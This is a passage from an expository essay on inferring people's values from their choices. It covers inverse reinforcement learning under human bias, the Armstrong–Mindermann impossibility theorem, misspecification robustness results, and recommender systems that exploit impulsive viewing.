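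But the observer may never find out how much she likes anything else. Suppose she watches only thrillers from the first evening. She might love thrillers and hate everything else, or like all genres equally. Either way she loses nothing by her choices, so both possibilities fit the no-regret assumption. Watching her choose more thrillers won't show which is true. This becomes a problem if the service loses its thrillers and has to recommend something else.

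The second kind of learner applies the softmax rule to estimates of her own enjoyment, which gradually become accurate. She never stops watching the genres she likes less, so the observer can learn about those too. If α is 1 and she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then thrillers are worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than documentaries. Her early experiments distort the observer's estimates of these differences, but they matter less as she watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on the observer's total error. These limits imply that the average error shrinks towards zero if she learns quickly enough.

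The result requires the observer to know α and the viewer's estimates to become accurate eventually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the limits on human reasoning. It also leaves out temptation. Someone who means to watch documentaries but gives in to thrillers every evening may know exactly what she likes, and waiting alone won't make her choices match her values.

### Judgements that people keep to themselves

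The employee who keeps quiet about a bullying manager may be afraid of what others will think. Galindo-Silva (2026), in *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, models this kind of silence in two stages, with an investment committee as the main illustration. Members first decide whether to keep up the habit of questioning proposals, which takes effort. When an unusual proposal arrives, those who have kept up the habit can see what is wrong with it and decide whether to vote against the majority. A member does so only if

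personal cost of dissenting ≤ benefit of standing by her judgement − expected loss of standing

How much standing a dissenter loses depends on how common dissent is. Colleagues can't tell a conscientious objection from troublemaking, so they judge by how often each occurs. If troublemakers and conscientious members each cast two dissenting votes a year, any dissenting vote has a 50% chance of coming from a troublemaker. If conscientious members cast 18 instead, the chance is only 10%, and colleagues have less reason to punish anyone. Two committees with the same kinds of members can therefore differ, with objections common and accepted in one but so rare in the other that they look hostile. Galindo-Silva calls the second situation a conformity trap.

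An observer who only counts votes can't tell why people don't dissent. Suppose 15 of 100 members vote against a bad proposal. In one case, 60 members have seen that it is bad, and 45 of them would vote against it if nobody were watching. Thirty of those 45 stay silent because of how their colleagues might react. In another case, only 20 members have seen the problem, and the five who don't vote against the proposal wouldn't do so even if nobody were watching. Galindo-Silva argues that behavior alone can't distinguish these cases as long as the degree of exposure stays the same. A secret ballot could help, since it would produce 45 votes against the proposal in the first case and 15 in the second.

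Over time, disapproval can also stop people from forming judgements at all, because asking questions attracts suspicion too. In this model, protecting dissenters immediately lets people act on judgements they already have, but it can't quickly restore the habit of forming them. So if a secret ballot changes few votes, that is weak evidence that the group never suppressed dissent.

Galindo-Silva doesn't fit the model to data from real committees. The model's "judgement" is also narrower than a better judgement. A member who thinks a proposal is bad may conclude, all things considered, that objecting isn't worth the damage to her career. Her silence then matches her better judgement. She has a judgement–choice gap only if she thinks she should object despite the consequences.

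### When mistakes reveal more

*Human irrationality* reports that these biases can make it easier to find out what people value, provided the observer models them correctly.

The paper starts from the *Bellman equation*, the standard formula for planning ahead:

V(s) = max over actions of the expected value of [reward + γ × V(next situation)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s, and γ is how much a person cares about the future. A perfectly rational planner uses the equation as it stands. The paper represents each bias as a change to one part of it:

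| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Take better actions more often, but not always | Random error |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Make good outcomes seem likelier | Optimism |
| Rewards | Give losses more weight than gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards | Count the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Caring about the future | Ignore everything beyond a few steps | Short-sightedness |

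The researchers simulated people with these and other biases in 20 small random worlds and had an observer choose among 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped the most. Many other strengths made the inference worse, so the result doesn't mean biases usually help.

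Behaviour reveals values only if people with different values behave differently. A perfectly rational version of Alice, who doesn't discount, goes to the café whenever the meal's later reward is above 10, so her walk looks the same whether that reward is 18 or 80. Alice herself goes to the nearer doughnut shop if the reward is below 17.5, sets out for the café but gives in on the way if it is between 17.5 and 33, and reaches the café if it is higher. An observer who knows that her *k* is 1 can therefore infer from a lapse that the reward is no more than 33, whereas the rational version's walk gives no upper limit.

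A driving simulation worked in much the same way. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether or not they liked to go fast, so an observer learned almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed tried to overtake and went off the road, while those who cared less merged. When drivers planned three steps ahead, the observer gained about half the information needed to identify their reward function with certainty.

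The paper also proves that in some cases softmax behaviour fully reveals someone's values while rational behaviour reveals nothing about them. For example, suppose one option is worth either 1 or 3 more than another. A rational person always takes the better option, so an observer never learns the size of the difference. A softmax chooser takes it more often when the difference is 3 than when it is 1, so an observer who knows α and sees enough choices can tell which it is. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues can learn more from a viewer who keeps making mistakes than from one who watches only thrillers.

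One suggestion in the paper is that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This idea would first need testing with real people, whose short-sightedness might not quite match the robot's model of it.

All these benefits depend on the observer having a suitable model of the bias, and assuming softmax choice instead can be worse than drawing no conclusion. But the model doesn't have to be exact. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but got its strength wrong still did better than one who assumed softmax choice. Alice's walk illustrates why. An observer who thought her *k* was 2 might greatly overestimate how much she enjoys vegetarian food, but would still correctly conclude that she values the café more than the doughnut.

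## Why choices alone cannot reveal what people value

Evans and colleagues could learn about Alice's values from her walk to the doughnut shop only because they had already assumed how she might go wrong. Collecting more data on her choices would not remove the need for such assumptions.

More data settles some questions. If a commuter always takes the coast road, an observer can't tell whether she likes the view or wants to arrive early, but he may find out when roadworks slow the traffic there. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that watching someone in sufficiently varied environments is enough to infer a reward function that also works in new environments. But such results assume that the observer knows how the person turns values into behaviour. If he has to infer both the values and that process, more observations may not help.

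### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines an observer who has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and thinks it is still far from solved.

If an assistant only has to do as well as the person, the table of her choices is enough, because the assistant can copy them. An assistant that copied the smoker would keep her at nineteen cigarettes a day. To do better than her, it has to know which entries in the table are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. A more accurate model of her behaviour doesn't help, since even a perfect one would only let the assistant imitate her perfectly. Christiano concludes that modelling a person's mistakes is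 the main part of the problem and can't be left as a later refinement.

Christiano accepts that simple accounts of error work for narrow tasks where people do nearly the right thing, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain is built to achieve doesn't help either, because the most likely answer is something like reproduction, and that isn't what the smoker means when she says what she wants. He also thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question of what people want was not well defined. An example from Infante and colleagues supports this possibility, because their SuperReasoner makes no errors and still has no fixed ranking of cake and fruit.

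### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any record of a person's choices is compatible with any values. They call a rule for what to do in every situation a *policy*, and they define a *planner* as anything that takes a reward function, which represents values, and returns a policy. Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

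The proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, the smoker's behaviour fits the hypothesis that she values her health above everything just as well as the hypothesis that she wants lung disease.

This may look like a trick, since nobody thinks that people's values have no effect on what they do. But an observer who rejects such a planner is relying on a belief about how people work that he didn't get from the table. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations of this degenerate kind. Suppose the smoker's policy is to smoke whenever a packet is within reach, and otherwise to get on with her day:

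| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | Advice that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Nothing, so every action is worth 0 | She follows her policy regardless of her values | It makes no difference what she does |
| Constant success | Whatever she does is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Carry on exactly as before |
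| Constant failure | Whatever she does is worth −1 and anything else is worth 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Do anything else |

All of these explanations predict every cigarette she smokes, so observing her further cannot favour one over another. Sensible explanations have a similar problem. One is that she values her health but is weak-willed about cigarettes. An observer can instead model her as having the opposite values, so that she wants to be ill, and add a planner that reverses those values again before she acts. Both models predict the same behaviour.

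An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by *regret*, the difference between the best result available and the result the assistant gets. They apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

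For example, suppose the assistant must order either cigarettes or nicotine patches. One is worth 1 to the smoker and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it orders the wrong one, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, the expected value is 0 and its expected regret is 1, whichever she wants. No strategy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

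Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Constant failure sounds like a contrived explanation, so one might expect this preference to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reason as follows:

1. An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy. A program for any explanation that fits is therefore, with a line or two added, a program for her policy. So it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy.
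2. To write one of the degenerate explanations, one can take the shortest program for her policy and add a few lines, such as "every action is worth 0".
3. So the degenerate explanations are about as short as any explanation that fits.
4. A sensible explanation contains further information, about which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. So it is longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for any programming language in which the extra lines are short. (Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character.) They offer the last step as a conjecture and support it by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would have to include its strength in each person and the reason it seems to be stronger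 for chocolate than for wine.

The conjecture is plausible, but even if it were false, simplicity would be a poor guide to the smoker's values. Suppose the shortest program for her policy first calculates what she really wants. That whole calculation can then be part of the planner in the fixed-habit explanation, which assigns her no values. An explanation that uses her real values would be slightly shorter at most, and it would be hardly any shorter than one that gives her the opposite values.

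Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and the degenerate explanations still count as simple. Limiting only the complexity of the values would favour the fixed habit, because its values are blank, while limiting only the planner's complexity would favour constant success, because its planner just takes the largest number.

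### Is, ought and shared assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. They treat a person's behaviour as the "is" and her reward function as the "ought".

What the smoker values is a fact about her, and psychologists might discover it by looking at more than her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, judging by his confidence, that she will lose. She would call for either reason, so the call alone doesn't show which she wanted. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell, but only if he knew that a certain quantity in her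 head represented her estimate of her chance of winning.

Knowing the processes behind a person's choices narrows Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" but doesn't close it. Even from a complete account of the processes that lead a smoker to light a cigarette, we couldn't tell which of them express her values and which are defects.

People can often work out what others want, and they often agree about it. If a man pushes a door marked "pull", nobody concludes that he enjoys pushing doors. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. People who reach the same conclusions must therefore share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and say that people can't have learned them from observation alone.

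This is a good and fairly encouraging answer, because researchers may be able to identify the assumptions and build them into a model. But people can share an assumption that is wrong, as Huckleberry Finn's neighbours did. They also agree less than the example of the door suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in Allais's problem were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. An account of someone's mistakes therefore depends partly on who gives it and which arguments they have recently heard.

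### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a program could learn people's biases with only a few assumptions. They illustrate the danger of assuming a particular bias with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A program that assumed the student was impatient might instead infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

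Shah and colleagues wanted the program to learn the student's planner instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, but this isn't enough to distinguish someone who always succeeds from someone with the opposite values who always fails. So they also assumed either that the person is close to a perfect planner or that the program is told what she wants in some of the tasks.

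They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around small grids with rewards and penalties on some squares. The 12 kinds of simulated person were a perfect planner, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a version of each of these six that also made random errors. A neural network modelled how the person planned. In one version, it learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, it first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted to the person's behaviour while inferring the rewards.

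The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards:

| What the program assumed about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| She plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| She follows the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Her rewards are known in some grids | 89.5% |
| She is close to a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Only that she always plans in the same way | 2.6% |

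The bottom row illustrates the theorem. With no assumption that the person plans well, the network found a planner and a set of rewards that together reproduced her behaviour, but the rewards were worthless as a guide to what she wanted. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. An engineer who chose a version by its predictive accuracy would therefore have ended up with the worthless rewards.

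Learning the planner also introduced errors, because the neural network only approximated good planning. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their full results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact calculation did well with everyone who made no random errors, but it did so badly with some of the others that it averaged only 71.9% overall. All of these people were simulated, however, and most were close to perfect planners, so it isn't clear how either method would do with a real smoker.

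In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah says that he couldn't precisely define "plans in the same way", since a single planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice, he relied on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions. Filan suggests creating tasks with known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. If someone wants to win, two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much to her as one, because they double her chance. This assumes that people value a gamble in proportion to its probabilities, and many people who face Allais's gambles don't.

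### Hidden information and long-term plans

Researchers who can't learn the whole planner have to assume part of it, and some of what they assume will be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans show how this kind of misspecification can lead to strange conclusions, even when the observer isn't wrong about a bias.

An observer may be wrong about what a person knows. Suppose someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe it works, she may have picked up the wrong bottle, or she may want one of its side effects. Each explanation implies something different about her values. Similarly, a program that assumes people have perfect memory may infer that someone who keeps forgetting her password likes resetting it.

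Even deciding what counts as an action requires an assumption. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the blow may not reflect the pilot's values. A program that labels the events in a video has to classify such reflexes as actions or not before it can infer anyone's values.

Long-term plans make it even harder to infer values from choices. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a small error about how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%. An observer who chose the more accurate model would then wrongly conclude that she enjoys boring work.

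The details of her work might reveal whether she is working towards a goal or enjoys the work for its own sake, because people work differently in the two cases. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain. A model can describe the underlying cause correctly and still predict less accurately than a cruder one. They point out that for a long time, programs that predicted the next word from the few words before it did better than programs that used grammar, although sentences do have a grammatical structure.

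They also simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for random errors assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it, the model attributed the whole episode to random error, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it started. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

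Some of these problems come from a shortage of data. Companies often have brief records of many people, or long records that cover only what each person does online. Such records might show a student reading course notes but omit the exam. Christiano's table would fill these gaps, but it still wouldn't show which entries were mistakes.

### Which errors are harmless

Some errors in the observer's model matter much more than others. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which ones an observer can make, even with unlimited data, and still infer a reward function that is as good as the true one. Their results for an observer who assumes softmax choice include:

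| The observer's error | What he can still rely on |
|---|---|
| He has the wrong value of α | He ranks every possible policy correctly |
| The person isn't softmax, but the best action is always her most likely one | He identifies the best policy, but may rank the others wrongly |
| He is wrong about how much she discounts the future | Nothing |
| He is wrong about what her actions are likely to lead to | Nothing |

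An observer who uses the softmax rule can be wrong about α and still infer the right order of values, because the rule depends only on α multiplied by the values. If his α is twice the true one, he infers values half the true size, but their order is still correct. Skalse and Abate show that if the observer instead assumes perfect planning, his model isn't robust to any error.

The result about the most likely action explains why softmax models often work well. If people usually do what is best for them, the models can work even when people's mistakes don't exactly follow the assumed pattern. But the smoker doesn't meet this condition if abstaining is better for her, because she smokes on nineteen occasions out of twenty.

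The "nothing" in the table means only that the observer can't be sure of getting exactly the right answer. But Skalse and Abate found that being only slightly wrong about discounting doesn't guarantee that his conclusions will be only slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank every policy alike. They prove that an error in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred values at a distance of about 0.5, where they have almost nothing to do with the true ones.

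Suppose, for example, that a woman values a reward one step away 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, but an observer thinks the figure is 0.91. He could assume that she gains 91,000 by entering a certain room and loses 100,000 by leaving it a step later. At his rate these cancel out, since 0.91 × 100,000 = 91,000, so adding them to her reward function doesn't change what he expects her to do. But at her real rate the loss counts for only 90,000. An assistant that planned for her using these rewards and her real rate would calculate that each visit to the room was worth 1,000 to her, and might send her there repeatedly.

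The same thing can happen with beliefs. If the observer thinks a coin is fair, he can add a gain of 100,000 for heads and an equal loss for tails without changing his predictions. But if the coin lands heads 51% of the time, he has added 2,000 to the expected value of every toss.

No sensible observer would attribute such values to anyone. Skalse and Abate analyze the worst case, and they note that an observer might avoid some of these failures by considering only a restricted set of reward functions. But the observer would need a normative assumption to be sure that the set contained the person's true values. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

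### When a nearly correct model is good enough

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, though they too begin with a pessimistic result. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose values are very different from the ones the observer infers. They do this by making the person unusually likely to take precisely the actions the observer happened to see. Real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

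Their main result excludes people like this by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as something becomes more valuable to a person, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. If someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, for example, making the chocolate better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, they prove that

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

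Here c is a positive number that is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to values. The error in the human model is the average difference, over the situations a person encounters, between how she acts and how the model predicts someone with her values would act. This difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. Halving the error in the model also halves the limit on the squared error in the values. For people who are short-sighted or have false beliefs about the effects of their actions, the limit shrinks in proportion as the bias shrinks.

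The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between. Still, in their experiments, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred values. Some experiments used simulated people with false beliefs or short-sighted plans. Others used people who were still learning the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier models of human error left out such learners by assuming that behaviour stays the same over time.

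In one experiment, ten real people tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The observer had to infer where they were trying to land. The observer's estimates improved steadily as Hong and colleagues made its model of the players more like the real players and less like an expert. This is encouraging, but in each experiment the observer had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Inferring everything a person cares about leaves much more room for error.

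*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that if a reward function close to the person's true one explains her behaviour in every environment, the values an observer infers will work about as well in new environments as her own behaviour does. This result applies to someone who is slightly mistaken about her task, but not to the smoker if the values that best explain her behaviour are far from her own.

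The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of values fits the data best, while Skalse and Abate allow for many and consider the worst. The two teams also measure error differently. Suppose one person values tea 0.004 more than coffee, and another values coffee 0.004 more than tea. With α = 1, the first chooses tea 50.1% of the time and the second 49.9%, so an observer could easily confuse them. Hong and colleagues would call this error tiny because the numbers are almost the same, while Skalse and Abate would call it as large as possible because the preferences are opposite. For a pair of drinks, Hong and colleagues' measure seems more sensible, but an assistant that pursued a slight preference single-mindedly could turn a tiny error into a large one.

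Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues don't show that log-concavity usually holds. Another limitation matters more for the smoker: the error in the human model depends on what the model predicts for someone with her *true* values. If she values abstaining more, a softmax model predicts that she will usually abstain, so the error is large. An observer who doesn't know her values can't discover this, because the same model fits her behaviour perfectly if he assumes that she likes smoking. The guarantee is that a good model leads to good inferences, but he can't work out from her choices whether his model is good.

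### Candidate normative assumptions

An observer therefore has to assume something about what counts as a mistake. Evidence beyond choices can help him, but he also needs assumptions to interpret it. Several are natural candidates, and each has exceptions:

- Regret signals error. A driver takes the road that is usually faster and gets stuck behind an accident. She may regret it all afternoon, but she chose well given what she knew.
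- Calm reflection outranks haste. A man jumps into a canal to save a child. With ten minutes to think, he might have talked himself out of it.
- People come close to getting what they want. A beginner at chess may badly want to win and lose every game.
- People plan in the same way in similar situations. An accountant can organise her clients' taxes months in advance and file her own return late every year.
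- Someone who gives up an option sees it as a temptation. A woman may sell her motorbike only because her husband worries about it.
- The calculation behind an action shows what the person wants. On her day off, a commuter who wants to go to the beach may absent-mindedly work out the quickest way to the office.
- Choices made under manipulation don't count. A campaign with exaggerated pictures of diseased lungs may frighten a smoker into quitting, and she may be grateful for the rest of her life.
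- People are the best judges of their own mistakes. A gambler may sincerely believe that his only mistake was to stop too soon.
- If nearly everyone calls something a mistake, it is one. Nearly everyone in Huck's town would have said that he was wrong to protect Jim.

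## Learning from judgements and choices together

Each of these assumptions sometimes fails, but they seldom all fail at once. A smoker might exaggerate her wish to quit when she talks to her doctor, but she probably wouldn't throw a full packet into a canal at night just to keep up the pretence. An observer can therefore learn about people's values from what they say, regret and put out of their own reach, as well as from what they choose. Each kind of evidence misleads in a different way, so each needs its own error model, which gives the probability that someone with particular values would say, regret or avoid something.

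### Two explanations of a doughnut habit

Suppose a woman often buys a doughnut for lunch, although she passes a vegetarian café on the way. An observer starts with even odds on two hypotheses: she prefers doughnuts, or she prefers the café but doughnuts tempt her. Both hypotheses predict her purchases equally well, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many doughnuts she buys.

Then she says, "I should go to the café." The observer thinks a tempted person would say this with probability 0.9 and a doughnut lover with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, so the odds that she is tempted are now 3 to 1. Later she pays for a bus that avoids the doughnut shop, which he thinks a tempted person would do with probability 0.4 and a doughnut lover with probability 0.05.

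| Evidence | Probability if she prefers doughnuts | Probability if she is tempted | Odds that she is tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her purchases | The same | The same | 1 to 1 |
| "I should go to the café" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 to 1 |
| Paying to avoid the shop | 0.05 | 0.4 | 24 to 1 |

Odds of 24 to 1 are a probability of 96%. The bus fare is stronger evidence than the remark, even though most tempted people wouldn't pay it, because a doughnut lover would pay it so rarely. If she had never mentioned the café, her silence would have moved the odds to 7 to 1 in favour of doughnuts, since only 10% of tempted people would keep quiet, compared with 70% of doughnut lovers.

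These conclusions depend on the error models. If vegetarian food is respectable in her office, a doughnut lover might make the same remark with probability 0.9. The observer then learns nothing from the remark, and the bus fare alone gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. Multiplying the ratios is also correct only if the remark and the fare are independent given her preference. If she made the remark and paid the fare to impress the same colleague, he has counted one piece of evidence twice.

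Her regret about doughnuts also has to be compared with her regret about other purchases. If she regrets 40% of her doughnuts and 35% of her café lunches, she probably regrets spending the money more than giving in to temptation.

### Signals as choices

*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) extends the softmax rule into a general method for building error models. The observer treats every signal as a choice, and considers what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. Someone who switches off a household robot could have let it carry on, so she probably thought that what it was about to do was worse than doing nothing. Her choice of signal is also informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have told it to be more careful, she probably thinks the danger is serious.

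People who know that a system is learning from them may act differently in order to teach it. A woman showing a robot how to cross a room might make an exaggerated detour round the carpet. Milli found that robots did better when they assumed that people were simply pursuing their goal than when they allowed for teaching, because people didn't teach in the way the robots' model predicted.

The recipe gives the wrong answer for a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard and sometimes eats them anyway. A robot that treats every biscuit she eats as a roughly rational choice might move the packet to the kitchen table to help her. But hiding the biscuits was also a choice, and it suggests the robot should leave them where they are.

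### Choosing what to choose from

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer have a model of people who restrict their own options. A person first chooses a *menu*, meaning a set of options, and later chooses something from it. Each option has a commitment value *c*, which is how good it would be if it were the only option, and a temptation value *t*, which is how strongly it pulls on her once it is available. From any menu she takes the option with the highest *c* + *t*. But when she chooses between menus beforehand, each menu is worth

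highest (*c* + *t*) on the menu − highest *t* on the menu

Suppose two people can go to a street with a café, a street with a doughnut shop, or a street with both:

| | Tempted diner | Doughnut lover |
|---|---|---|
| Café meal | *c* = 10, *t* = 0 | *c* = 10, *t* = 0 |
| Doughnut | *c* = 4, *t* = 8 | *c* = 12, *t* = 0 |
| What she buys if both are available | Doughnut (12 against 10) | Doughnut (12 against 10) |
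| Value of the street with only the café | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the street with only the doughnut shop | 4 | 12 |
| Value of the street with both | 4 | 12 |

The tempted diner and the doughnut lover buy the same things on every street, but the tempted diner would rather go where there are no doughnuts, and the doughnut lover would rather go where there are some. A person can prefer a street without doughnuts even if she never gives in to them. If the doughnut's temptation value were 5, the tempted diner would buy the café meal on the street with both, since the meal's 10 is more than the doughnut's 9. That street would still be worth only 5 to her, because resisting the doughnut takes effort.

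Milli proves that no method can infer people's preferences between menus from their choices within those menus. For any record of such choices, we can describe a second person who would have made the same choices but ranks single-option menus in the opposite order. Her commitment values are the reverse of the first person's, and her temptation values are adjusted so that each sum *c* + *t* stays the same. This is a narrower version of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it holds even if the observer already knows that the person faces this kind of temptation.

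The observer can solve the problem by asking about menus. For each pair of options, he asks whether she would rather have both available or only the first, and then both or only the second. Her two answers show which option she would take and which is more tempting. He doesn't have to ask about every menu, because a menu's value depends only on the option she would take from it and the most tempting one on it. Ten options make 1,023 possible menus, but at most 55 different values to put in order. Milli proves that the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and more slowly if an approximate ranking is enough.

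The proof assumes that she answers without error and foresees her temptations. A naive diner like Alice expects to walk past the doughnuts, so she would say an extra shop makes no difference. People also restrict their options for reasons other than temptation, such as pleasing a worried husband. Finally, Milli chooses to learn the preferences people have before temptation arises. This is a normative assumption, though a natural one for somebody who has just paid to keep temptation away.

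### Preferences about preferences

People can also say which influences on their decisions they don't want. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes starting with someone's revealed preferences and correcting only the biases that she herself regards as biases. These include factors that she doesn't want to affect her, such as prejudice or worry, and ways in which her decisions fall short of a standard she accepts, such as sticking to a plan. A craving would then count as a bias in a smoker who wishes it had no effect on her, but not in one who is happy with it. Similarly, when two people broke transitivity to avoid regret, the choice would count as a bias only for the one who wanted to correct it.

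A standard that someone accepts in general can be wrong in a particular case. For example, many people accept the rule about irrelevant alternatives, but a polite dinner guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, and would leave that same slice if the largest were already gone. She breaks her own rule, and on reflection she would probably keep her manners and make an exception. Armstrong deals with this by adding further levels, so that a preference about her standards can overrule one of them.

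In Armstrong's simple version, preferences about preferences always override the preferences they are about. Armstrong is unsure about this, since a person might want to procrastinate less, but not if it made her less imaginative. The man who was raised to be ashamed of resting is a more serious problem, because his wish not to act on his tiredness is itself the mistake. It seems safer to treat preferences about preferences as one more kind of evidence, with an error model that allows for upbringing and shame.

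A system that asks people about their biases can also manipulate the answers through its choice of questions. Armstrong suggests that it should instead infer what someone wanted from data it can't affect, such as her behaviour over the past year. But that data would rarely include comments on her own biases, so the system would have to guess what she would have said if asked, and the guess again depends on the question.

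### What to show next

Companies that recommend videos and posts know a lot about what people watch but very little about what those people think they should watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how this can mislead even a company whose only aim is to make its users happy.

They model each user as two selves. A forward-looking self decides whether to visit and would like to see a certain number of items. An impulsive self sometimes moves on to the next item before the other can object. The model has four quantities:

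- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while she still wants more.
- *W* is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

She wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once she has had enough, she watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) on average before she gets away. So

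average session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, she stays away. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so that she wants five videos, and the company gradually makes its videos more moreish:

| *p* | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Average session | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
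| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | She stays away | 0 |

The company sees sessions grow from five videos to nine, and then its user leaves. If it had instead raised *q* until she really wanted nine videos, sessions would also have averaged nine, but each session would have been worth 9 to her. The company can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone.

A little extra evidence distinguishes users who are hooked from users who are enjoying themselves. The company could ask users how long they meant to stay. If they wanted five videos and watched nine, the model gives a *p* of 0.8. The company could also test a feature that suggests taking a break, which should shorten sessions a lot if users are hooked and hardly at all if they are enjoying themselves. Or it could check whether longer sessions come with fewer visitors.

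Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because it also falls to zero when users never visit. Moreish videos aren't always bad either, since a video can be hard to stop watching because it is good. The model also assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the user's real ones, and that she foresees how long she will stay. A naive user, who lacks this foresight, would keep coming back for sessions that harmed her, so a steady number of visitors isn't proof that they benefit.

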